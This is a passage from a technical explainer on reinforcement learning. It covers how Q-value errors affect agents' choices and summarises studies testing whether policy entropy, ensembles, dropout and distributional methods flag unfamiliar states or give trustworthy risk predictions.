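Training is slow to remove such an error. If every estimate in the game is 15 too high, the targets are also too high, by 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The agent learns from the difference between estimate and target, which on average is only 0.15. Even if each round moved every estimate all the way to its target, the agent would need 69 rounds to halve the error. Correction is faster near the end of an episode, where the targets contain more real reward and less estimate. Developers who watch only the score and the average training error would notice very little.

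A much smaller error can ruin the agent's play if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. Suppose an action called "collect" gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, forever, and waiting gives none. With γ = 0.99, collecting at every step is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10, and waiting once before collecting is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. An agent that correctly values collecting at 10 but values waiting at 10.1 will wait. A single wait lowers its return by only 0.1, but the agent will wait again, and receive no reward, for as long as waiting has the higher estimate. If it keeps learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, it will switch to collecting after ten waits, but if its training has ended, it will never switch.

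| | True values | Estimates | Largest error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 10 and 8 | 25 and 23 | 15 | Right |
| Reversed order | 10 and 9.9 | 10 and 10.1 | 0.2 | Wrong |

In real agents, the errors are rarely the same for every action and state. In the 2018 experiments, some plain Q-learning runs scored reasonably well despite values around 1,000, which van Hasselt and colleagues take as a sign that the actions were still ranked roughly correctly. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, though. Bootstrapping spreads errors unevenly, so an agent may prefer one state to another only because the first state's value is more inflated.

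The size of the values matters when someone uses them as forecasts. If an operator lets the agent continue only when it predicts a return of at least 20, the agent with estimates of 25 and 23 would continue, although its true expected return is at most 10.

### What random actions and replay preserve

A Q-learning agent is less likely than a policy-gradient agent to neglect alternatives to its preferred action. Its random moves keep trying every action at a rate set by ε, however much higher it values the preferred one, whereas a policy-gradient agent without an entropy bonus can almost stop trying some actions. The size of a Q-learning update also doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take the action, and the replay memory lets the agent learn from the same rare attempt many times.

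This protection has limits. The memory eventually discards old experience, and a value network that has lost plasticity learns less from what remains. Designers also tend to reduce ε. Van Hasselt and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 in their tuned version of Double DQN. At that rate, the agent needs about 2,800 visits instead of 280 to make the seven tries that would correct its low estimate of the move to the right.

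Random actions keep providing evidence, but the Q-learning update does not record how much evidence an estimate is based on. It only moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward a target. Suppose estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. An action that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode has an estimated value of 0.5 after one try. An action that always gives 0.5 and ends the episode has almost the same estimate after a hundred tries. The agent treats the two as equally good, although one more try would raise the first estimate to 0.95 and leave the second practically unchanged.

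Some exploration methods deliberately add a bonus to the value of actions the agent has seldom tried. Overestimation also raises values, but regardless of how much the agent knows. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2015) call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

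## Do the agents' ordinary outputs give warning in unfamiliar states?

An agent that detected an OOD state could stop, request human help or hand over to a simpler program. The alarm needing the least extra computation would use numbers the agent already produces. A policy-gradient agent has its policy entropy and the probability of its most likely action, and a Q-learning agent has the gap between its two highest Q-values. High entropy, a low top probability or a narrow gap would trigger the alarm.

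Researchers usually grade such an alarm by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. An alarm that scores well above 0.5 can still miss most unfamiliar states. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of familiar states. The alarm would then catch 12 per cent of unfamiliar states with an AUC of 0.63, 23 per cent with 0.74 and 45 per cent with 0.86.

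### Why the outputs need not change

Training adjusts a network to do well on the states in its data. The network also produces outputs in other states, but the usual objectives don't train it to have high policy entropy or narrow gaps between action values there.

The outputs can become more confident in unfamiliar states. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that classifiers built from ReLU neurons almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. An active ReLU neuron passes its input on unchanged, so while the same neurons stay active, the network computes a linear function, f(x) = Vx + a. Far enough out along any straight line, no more neurons switch on or off, so the differences between the outputs nearly always grow linearly with distance. Softmax turns a large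 difference into a probability close to 1.

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions using one sensor, whose readings stayed between −1 and 1 during training. The first action's score exceeds the second's by 2x, where x is the reading. At x = 1, the robot takes the first action with probability 0.88, and the policy's entropy is 0.37 nats. If the sensor breaks and reads 5, the probability rises to 0.99995 and the entropy falls to 0.0005 nats. An alarm triggered by high entropy would therefore be less likely to go off for the broken sensor than for a working one.

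Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, but a softmax policy has the same mathematical form. In a Q-network with ReLU neurons, the gaps between action values would widen in the same way. The result is less relevant to agents that play from images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. A screen of static has a different pattern from a Breakout screen, but its pixel values fall within the same range, so the theorem does not predict whether a Breakout agent would be more or less confident on it.

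### What a gap between Q-values measures

The size of a Q-value gap depends on the unit of reward. In the earlier example, collecting at every step is worth 10.0 and waiting once first is worth 9.9. A softmax of these two values gives 52 per cent for collecting and 48 per cent for waiting, which looks like near-total doubt. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values to 1,000 and 990, and the softmax then gives collecting more than 99.99 per cent, even though the agent has the same experience and makes the same choices.

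Dividing each gap by the typical gap in training would remove the effect of the unit, but the result still wouldn't measure how much evidence the agent has. The gap is narrow because waiting delays the return by only one step, and it would still be 0.1 if the agent had tried both actions a million times. Narrow gaps are also common in familiar states. While the ball in Breakout travels up to the bricks, the paddle's direction hardly matters for a few frames, so an alarm based on narrow gaps would go off repeatedly during normal play.

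If the weight of the entropy bonus is fixed, a policy's entropy also depends on the reward unit. With a weight of 1, multiplying the rewards in this example by 100 would lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.0005 nats. SAC can counteract this by adjusting the weight automatically, but then the programmer's entropy target largely determines the average entropy.

### Policy entropy on unseen levels

There is still reason to expect entropy to give warning of unfamiliar states. A new policy is usually close to random everywhere, and successful training makes it more decisive in the states it visits. Entropy then stays high in unvisited states, unless the weights that all states share spread the effect and lower it everywhere. In the extreme case of the Breakout agent that moves left with probability 0.97 on every screen, entropy is the same in familiar and unfamiliar states, so the AUC would be exactly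 0.5.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They trained 40 PPO agents, each on four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight whose return had converged at the maximum of 10. Each of the eight then played its four training levels to produce familiar states and newly generated levels to produce unfamiliar ones.

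They measured entropy with two copies of each policy, one saved after the first update and one after the last. For comparison, they trained three detectors that use only the images. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images and reconstructs unusual ones less accurately. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn from artificially generated outliers.

| Alarm score | Median AUC over eight agents |
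|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy after the last update | 0.63 |

Sedlmeier and colleagues conclude that policy entropy is highly competitive as a detector, but this holds only for the copy of the policy saved after the first update. The entropy of the fully trained policy had the lowest median of the five, and its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Since operators would deploy the trained policy, they would have to run the early copy alongside it as a separate detector to get the better result.

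Oddly, a policy that has barely begun to learn detects unfamiliar levels better than one that has mastered the game. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features and later focuses on those that matter for the score. Alternatively, the first update, based on roughly 17,000 steps of play, may make the policy slightly more decisive only on what it has just seen, and further training may spread this decisiveness to other levels. Testing an untrained network would help show how much of the effect comes from learning, but the researchers saved copies only after the first and last updates.

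### Policy entropy in later stages of Atari games

Bykovets and colleagues found no useful signal of unfamiliar states in policy entropy or top action probability. They trained PPO agents for a million steps on four Atari games. They took the unfamiliar states from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents were not good enough to reach, so that the states were ones that really occur in the games.

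They compared these two measures with the disagreement among parts of a network. Their preferred method, Masksembles, uses four fixed masks, each switching off some neurons. This produces four overlapping sub-networks, and the alarm score is the standard deviation of their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout works similarly but draws a new random mask for every prediction. The table shows the AUC for each game.

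| Alarm score | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Top action probability | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Masksembles, policy disagreement | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Masksembles, value disagreement | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Dropout, policy disagreement | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Dropout, value disagreement | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

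Entropy and top probability were about as good as guessing at detecting unfamiliar states in every game. No method worked well on Space Invaders. Across the four games, Masksembles was the most consistent method, although dropout had the highest score in three of them.

Bykovets and colleagues calculated these entropy figures from the average of the sub-networks' action probabilities, not from the output of an unmodified agent. The entropy failed to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states, even though it included some of the disagreement between sub-networks that worked well as a separate measure. Averaging should have helped, because disagreement raises the entropy of the average. For example, if one sub-network gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, each has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

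The methods that gave better warnings generally lowered the agents' scores. Agents with Masksembles scored 10 per cent less than ordinary PPO on Seaquest, 23 per cent less on Ms. Pac-Man and 32 per cent less on Space Invaders, though 11 per cent more on Berzerk. Agents with four completely separate networks did far worse, scoring 123 on Seaquest compared with 3,899 for ordinary PPO. Bykovets and colleagues suspect this is because each network had to learn partly from moves the other three had chosen, which does not suit an on-policy method.

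They also trained simulated robots, whose policy entropy cannot warn of unfamiliar states. The entropy depends only on the standard deviation σ of a robot's actions, and each robot uses the same σ in every state, so the entropy stays the same even when the robot is upside down or on a surface it has never encountered.

Value estimates can also disagree for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The estimates for the simulated ant differed strongly at the start of each episode, when the ant appears in mid-air. It has been in this situation many times, but its actions have little effect until it lands.

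### Why the two studies differ

The results differ less than the conclusions suggest. For fully trained policies, entropy had a median AUC of 0.63 in CoinRun and between 0.45 and 0.53 on Atari. Both are poor, but we still need to explain why entropy gave some signal in CoinRun and none on Atari.

How much entropy the agents still had in familiar states may be part of the explanation. The CoinRun agents' entropy had fallen as they mastered four levels, so it had room to be higher in unfamiliar states. The Atari agents trained for less than half as many steps and were still far from finishing their games, so they may have remained undecided in many familiar states. Bykovets and colleagues used an entropy bonus, weighted 0.01 in three games and 0.2 in Seaquest, which keeps entropy up in familiar states too.

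The unfamiliar states also differed. In CoinRun, the trained agent encountered them while playing new levels, whereas on Atari, human players produced them and the agent only processed the recorded images. New CoinRun levels can also contain scenes that look almost like the training levels, which would limit any detector's AUC.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. An experiment would show which of them matter if it measured entropy in a single game at many points during training, with several weights for the bonus and different numbers of training levels. Variety in training could make the warning harder to interpret, because an agent that has seen thousands of levels may play a new one well. Sedlmeier and colleagues say it would be valuable to separate new states that the agent can handle from those it cannot.

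### Watching inputs, policies and values

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested whether switching to a safer program when an alarm goes off improves results. The agent was Pensieve, an actor-critic system that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. Playback stalls if the quality is too high for the connection. The safer program was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that works well on many networks.

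Rotman and colleagues compared three alarms:

- The **state alarm** ignored the agent and checked whether recent connection speeds looked like those in the training data.
- The **policy alarm** measured how far the action probabilities of five agents differed. The agents had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.
- The **value alarm** measured how far five value networks differed when all of them predicted returns for the same agent.

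They used six sets of connection speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial, and tested all 30 pairings in which the training and test sets differed. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that all three versions delivered the same video quality when training and test conditions matched.

Without an alarm, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based under changed conditions, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Each alarm improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The policy alarm was the least reliable. With it, Pensieve's average was still below that of random choice, and its worst result was much lower than with the other two alarms, although its median was slightly higher. Pensieve's average and worst results were highest with the state alarm, and its best single result came with the value alarm.

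The policy alarm measured disagreement among agents, so this experiment did not test raw entropy. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. Such agents would disagree even under familiar conditions, so the threshold would have to be so high that the alarm missed real changes. The value networks did not have this problem because they all evaluated the same policy.

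Results from Bykovets and colleagues support this explanation. When they trained several PPO agents independently and compared the agents' value estimates, the AUC was between 0.16 and 0.34 in four environments. An AUC below 0.5 means the estimates usually differed more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. Each value network predicted returns for a different policy, so the estimates could differ even if all of them were accurate.

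The state alarm was also by far the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra agent and four hours for each extra value network. However, it had to examine only averages and standard deviations of recent connection speeds. Images contain thousands of numbers, and unusual images are harder to detect, as the autoencoder's median AUC of 0.65 on CoinRun illustrates.

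### How the two families cope with change

The agents in these three studies all learn a policy and a value function together, so the studies do not test whether the gap between Q-values warns of unfamiliar states. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compare Q-learning and policy-gradient agents in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, but they measure how well the agents perform after the task changes. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one aspect of the task and let the agents keep learning.

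A score from 0 to 1 summarises each agent's response. It combines success before and after the change with success at the end of training, minus a penalty for slow recovery. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on a different side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| The agent's view shifts by one cell | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
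| The obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| The rewards change | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| The agent's Q-values or action scores become rounded | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

No method was best in every condition, and neither family was consistently better than the other. DQN performed best with moving obstacles but worst with a new starting side, where A2C performed best. Wibowo and colleagues caution that results varied widely between runs and that several of the differences between methods are small compared with this variation.

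The agents also differed just before the change, when DQN succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes, A2C in 81 per cent and PPO in 73 per cent. DQN's success rate could therefore fall further. PPO was still improving, so its success rate was higher after the shift in view or the rounding than before. Results from a small grid with one target may also be a poor guide to larger tasks.

The study also shows little about the first moments after a change, when a warning would be most useful. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect, but they calculate success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. When DQN had to start from a different side, its average fell by exactly 0.02, which implies that all five runs failed their first episode after the change. It would be interesting to know whether the Q-values in those episodes differed from usual.

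None of the four studies directly compares the two families' confidence. Researchers could do this by training DQN and PPO on the same levels until they played equally well, showing both agents the same unfamiliar states, and comparing the AUC of DQN's Q-value gaps with that of PPO's entropy. For now, the case against relying on Q-value gaps rests mainly on the arguments about reward units and unconstrained outputs, while experiments also support the case against relying on entropy.

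### Using entropy to decide when to ask for help

Some systems already use policy entropy as a trigger. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, trained small PPO agents that could ask a large vision-language model for advice. The system, SAGE, divides the policy's entropy by its maximum:

Ĥ = H / ln(number of actions)

If Ĥ is above a fixed threshold, the agent queries the model for an action and takes it. The agent later trains to imitate these actions. It queries the model only during training.

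The method worked very well on some tasks. In CardMaze, a card-matching game that pays out only after five correct choices in a row, SAGE reached the maximum score of 1.000, while ordinary PPO scored 0.007 and the vision-language model alone scored 0. Depending on the task, the agents asked for help on 1.2 to 13.3 per cent of training steps. In LavaGap, a navigation task that PPO could already solve, the advice lowered the score from 0.945 to 0.688.

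Bonetta and colleagues justify the trigger by citing work by Sedlmeier and colleagues as evidence that entropy is a useful signal of uncertainty. The CoinRun experiment supports this better for a policy at the start of training than for a finished one, and SAGE makes most of its requests early. Entropy is high in most states at that stage because the agent has learned little about any of them. The trigger may therefore act partly as a timer that phases out help as training proceeds, and SAGE's good results do not show that the trigger can pick out unfamiliar states.

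Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can be high when several actions are equally good, and that it does not indicate whether advice will be useful. They also warn that policies "can become confident without becoming competent". If the agent imitates a wrong suggestion, its entropy falls in similar states, and it becomes less likely to ask for advice again.

This can happen quickly. Suppose the agent has four equally likely actions, so Ĥ = 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the model suggests the same wrong action five times and the agent imitates it each time with a step size of 1, the probability of that action reaches 0.84. Ĥ drops to 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the agent then makes the mistake without asking for a suggestion.

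SAGE tries to limit this by giving more weight to advice with a higher estimated advantage, but the weighting made no consistent difference in the experiments. Bonetta and colleagues point out that the critic cannot judge advice well before the agent has had any successes, which is when the agent asks for advice most often.

The trigger is useless once a policy has collapsed. The Breakout agent that moves left with probability 0.97 has Ĥ = 0.12 on every screen, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would never ask for help, however badly it played. A PPO agent whose features have collapsed has nearly equal action probabilities in every state, so its Ĥ is close to 1 and it would ask all the time, even in states that it once handled well. For a Q-learning agent with four actions and ε = 0.1, Ĥ is always 0.25, so it would ask in every state or in none, depending on the threshold.

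## Can Q-learning be given an uncertainty that holds up?

Plain DQN outputs one value estimate for each action, with no indication of how reliable it is. Researchers have extended it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. The other is distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the distribution of returns that an action might bring. The spread of that distribution should reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.

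Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that confusing the spread of returns with uncertainty about their average can lead to very poor decisions. For example, an agent that explored wherever the predicted range of returns was wide would keep betting on a coin toss forever, because the payoff would still vary after the agent had learned the odds.

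### Reading the disagreement between networks

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, split the upper part of a DQN into ten branches, or heads, which share the layers that process the image. Each head outputs its own Q-values and has its own target network. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends. The name comes from the statistical bootstrap, which trains each copy of a model on a different random sample of the data. (It has nothing to do with bootstrapping in the sense of training on one's own estimates.)

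Suppose five heads estimate the value of moving left in three states:

| State | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.2, 4.3, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 4.2 |
| Unfamiliar, heads disagree | 4.2, 1.1, 6.9, 2.8, 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.10 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar, heads agree | 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

An agent with only the mean would treat all three states alike. The standard deviation indicates the risk of error in the second state, where the error of 3.2 is about one and a half standard deviations. In the third state the error is just as large, but the standard deviation gives no indication of it. Disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between heads, and heads that learn from the same games with the same algorithm will also share errors, such as overestimation.

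In their Atari experiments, Osband and Blundell's team trained every head on all the data instead of giving each its own sample. This saved computation, and the agent performed about equally well whatever share of the data each head received. The heads then differed only because they started from different random weights and trained towards different targets, but this was enough for exploration. Across 49 games, the agent's peak scores roughly matched those of an ordinary DQN, and it reached human level about 30 per cent faster. The researchers warn that random starting weights will not keep the heads different in every problem, and that sharing layers makes them less diverse.

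### Keeping the networks apart

The trouble is clearest when the agent has not yet found any reward. A network that outputs zero in every state fits this experience perfectly. All the heads may therefore agree on zero in states the agent has never visited, including one that holds a large reward.

The remedy that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer propose is to add a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each head. Training never changes the prior. It changes only the other part of the head, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Suppose the agent has learned that a familiar state is worth 0, and that each head's trainable part outputs the same number in a new state as in the familiar one:

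| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, familiar state | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Trainable part, both states | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Estimate, familiar state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior, new state | 1.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Estimate, new state | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

The heads agree where there are data, but where there are none their predictions differ with a standard deviation of about 1.1. When the agent follows the fourth head, it will visit the new state. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method provably draws samples from the exact Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because the trainable part could happen to cancel the prior in new states too.

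In one test, the agent earned a reward only by moving right at every one of N steps along a chain, and each move right carried a small penalty. An agent exploring at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn this. Of three versions of bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks, only the one with added priors learned to solve long chains, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. In a second test, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, and was penalized for moving the cart. Only the version with priors earned any positive reward, while ordinary DQN, the ensemble without priors and D4PG, a distributional method, earned none. The priors improved exploration in both tests, but this doesn't show that the networks' disagreement matches the size of their error, because exploring well requires only that some network is optimistic about a new state.

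The dropout method from the PPO experiments is an alternative to an ensemble and needs less compute. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, copying every item in the dataset any number of times leaves the variation in the network's output unchanged. A dropout network therefore gives the same uncertainty about a slot machine after one payout and one failure as after a thousand of each. They call the proof "somewhat contrived", but it concerns the amount of data, which epistemic uncertainty should track. Some later versions learn the dropout rate from the data, which helps but doesn't guarantee how fast the uncertainty shrinks.

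Uncertainty can also be lost when value estimates pass back from one state to the state before it. Suppose a state leads, without reward, to the unfamiliar state where the heads gave 4.2, 1.1, 6.9, 2.8 and 6.0. The earlier state's value is then almost as uncertain. If each head trains on its own estimate with γ = 0.99, the values for the earlier state have a standard deviation of 2.08. If all the heads train towards the average instead, they all learn 4.16 and the disagreement disappears. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this by giving each head its own target.

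### Predicting the spread of returns

Suppose one action always brings a return of 5, and another brings 0 or 10 with equal probability. DQN values both at 5. A distributional agent learns a random return Z for each action instead of its average, using the target

r + γ Z(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest mean in the next state. Three methods represent Z differently:

- **C51** fixes 51 evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each.
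- **QR-DQN** fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With four quantiles, it would represent the gamble as 0, 0, 10 and 10, each with probability ¼.
- **IQN** takes the quantile as an input and outputs the matching return, so it needs no fixed grid.

The way a return distribution is represented can itself create spread. When a return falls between two grid points, C51 splits its probability between them, with more going to the nearer point, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) describes. If the points are 0.8 apart and an action always brings 1.0, C51 puts 75 per cent of the probability on 0.8 and 25 per cent on 1.6. The mean is still 1.0, but the distribution now has spread even though the return is certain.

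C51 greatly improved scores in many Atari games, but it could have done so even if its predicted distributions were wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists possible reasons for the improvement other than accurate distributions. For example, a distribution may be a more stable training target than a single number, or predicting it may teach the network more about the game.

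Each learned quantile is also estimated from limited data, so it has epistemic uncertainty of its own. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the sampling variability of learned quantiles is still poorly understood.

An agent can use both additions together. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) trains several distributional critics for an agent with continuous actions. Disagreement between the critics steers exploration during training, and the predicted spread of returns makes the final policy cautious. All the critics share one target, so their disagreement shrinks for any action the agent has tried often. It measures how new an action is, but by the argument above it leaves out uncertainty about what happens afterwards.

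### Do the additions flag unfamiliar states?

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested bootstrap heads and dropout in value-based agents on two tasks. In the first, the agent walked from a random start in one room to a random goal in another, on a grid of 12 by 4 cells. They trained it with starts on the left and goals on the right, then moved both one column further at a time. In the second, the agent learned to land a spacecraft on a pad in the upper left of the screen, and the test versions moved the pad step by step towards the lower right. An alarm went off when uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above its training average.

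They scored the alarms by F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many alarms were right, and how many unfamiliar states triggered one.

| Source of uncertainty | F1, grid | F1, spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bootstrap heads, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903, with priors |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

With bootstrap heads, the alarm improved as the task moved further from training, and uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell. Dropout showed no such pattern. On the grid, its uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third changes even though the return also fell.

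The F1 scores above 0.9 are more convincing than the lower ones. If half the states are unfamiliar, an alarm that goes off in every state scores 0.667, so a score of 0.674 on the mildest change is close to useless. The threshold is also loose, since about 16 per cent of familiar states would set off the alarm if uncertainty in training followed a bell curve.

Charpentier and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ensembles when they compared four additions to DQN: dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and an evidential network. They trained the agents to balance a pole, swing up a two-part arm and land a spacecraft, with five seeds each. For the OOD test, they replaced every observation with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise very well, while dropout and the 80-network ensemble did poorly.

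The two successful methods measure how close a state is to the training data. Deep kernel learning compares the network's internal representation of a state with a set of learned reference points, and its uncertainty rises to a fixed maximum far away from them. The evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover that representation and turns the density into a number of imaginary observations, n. It then averages its prediction with a prior that counts as one observation:

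estimate = (prior + n × prediction) / (1 + n)

With a prior of 0 and a prediction of 4.2, the estimate is 4.16 if n is 99 but only 0.04 if n is 0.01. The count n serves as the record of evidence that the slot-machine agent lacked. The evidential network was also the only one of the four whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training.

Both methods have a proof that uncertainty becomes high far from the training data, but the proof applies to states infinitely far away. Like the theorem about overconfident ReLU networks, it is therefore of little use for images. Random noise is also an easy unfamiliar state to detect, because nothing in the task resembles it.

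It isn't clear why ensembles did well in one study and badly in the other. The lack of priors in the second can't be the whole reason, because Sedlmeier and colleagues' plain bootstrap heads also did well on the grid. The type of unfamiliar state may matter more, though neither study ran the other's test. Moving the pad leaves most of the observation meaningful, while noise can produce any input, including ones for which the networks happen to give similar estimates.

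Charpentier and colleagues also found that agents that chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty learned faster than agents that sampled from their aleatoric uncertainty, and coped better with disturbed versions of the task. Confusing the two therefore reduces reward, as the coin example suggests.

### Checking predicted risks against the simulator

All these tests compare uncertainty between sets of states, but they don't check its size against the truth. For distributional agents, one can do this by restarting a simulator from the same state many times and recording the returns. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, did so for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of much simplified Atari games. The study used 33 runs, with five seeds per game for QR-DQN and three per game for each of the other two agents.

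Prasad looked for states where the predicted distributions would change a cautious user's choice. Suppose QR-DQN predicts these four quantiles for its two best actions:

| | Quantiles | Mean | Average of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5.00 | 4 |
| Action B | 1, 4, 6, 8 | 4.75 | 1 |

The means are close, but B is worse when things go badly and better when they go well. To measure such a trade-off, Prasad takes the average distance between matching quantiles and subtracts the distance between the means:

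Δ = (3 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 − 0.25 = 1.5

If A were at least as good at every quantile, the two terms would be equal and Δ would be zero. No user who prefers higher returns would then have a reason to choose B, however cautious or daring. (The average of the worst outcomes, which many risk-averse agents maximise, goes by the name of conditional value at risk, or CVaR.)

For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states from the agent's play, ranked them by predicted Δ and selected 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2 per cent. He restarted the game from each selected state 2,000 times for each of the two actions, forcing that action first and then letting the agent play greedily. The outcomes varied because the games include random events and the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the chosen one.

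A predicted trade-off counts as refuted if it is larger than the measured returns allow at 95 per cent confidence. It counts as confirmed if the measured trade-off is larger than sampling noise alone would produce.

### Two ways to get a convincing wrong answer

Prasad's first two attempts failed in opposite directions. Copying a game in the usual way also copies its random number generator, so all the restarts replayed the same future. The true returns seemed to have no spread, and every predicted risk looked false. Nothing crashed, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game with random events had become perfectly predictable. Giving every copy a new random seed fixes this.

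The second problem is sampling noise. Two finite samples from one distribution never match exactly, so the measured Δ is above zero even when the true Δ is zero. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, 200 restarts gave an average Δ of about 0.07 from noise alone, and 5 per cent of samples gave more than about 0.22. The second attempt used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and counted two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of restarts, so going from 200 to 2,000 reduces it about threefold. The final version also measures the noise separately for each state.

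### What the audit found

The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs that the audit refuted in the top 2 per cent of states in each ranking. The figures in brackets are for all other audited states.

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) |

The audit confirmed no trade-offs in these runs. The average correlation between predicted and measured trade-offs was between −0.11 and 0.08. In a fifth of the top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the network predicted trade-offs of up to 0.44.

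The top of the ranking differs from the rest partly because the test can't refute a prediction too small to stand out from the noise. Prasad therefore shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among each run's audited states and repeated the test. The audit refuted 81 per cent of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79 per cent of the strongest real ones, so the agents did no better than chance at placing their strongest predictions. Sorting predictions by size selects the largest errors, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning selects the largest overestimates.

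A result with no confirmations might mean that the audit can't detect real risk. To test this, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble on 0.5 plus or minus a visible amount. The audit confirmed the trade-off in 97 per cent of states, missing only those where the gamble was zero. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed the trade-off in 96 to 100 per cent of states at every gamble size, down to 0.05. The correlations with the truth were 0.92 and 0.89, so QR-DQN can learn real risks and the audit can detect them.

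However, the corridor is an easy case because its risk comes from the next reward and is visible on the screen. In a game, the risk may lie many steps ahead. Prasad acknowledges having no ground truth for faint risks that depend on how the game unfolds. The MinAtar games also seem to contain almost no real trade-offs large enough to detect, so the correlation there should be near zero whatever the agents predict. Results on these games clearly show that the agents predict risks that do not exist, but they barely test whether the agents would miss real ones.

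### Does acting on the predictions help?

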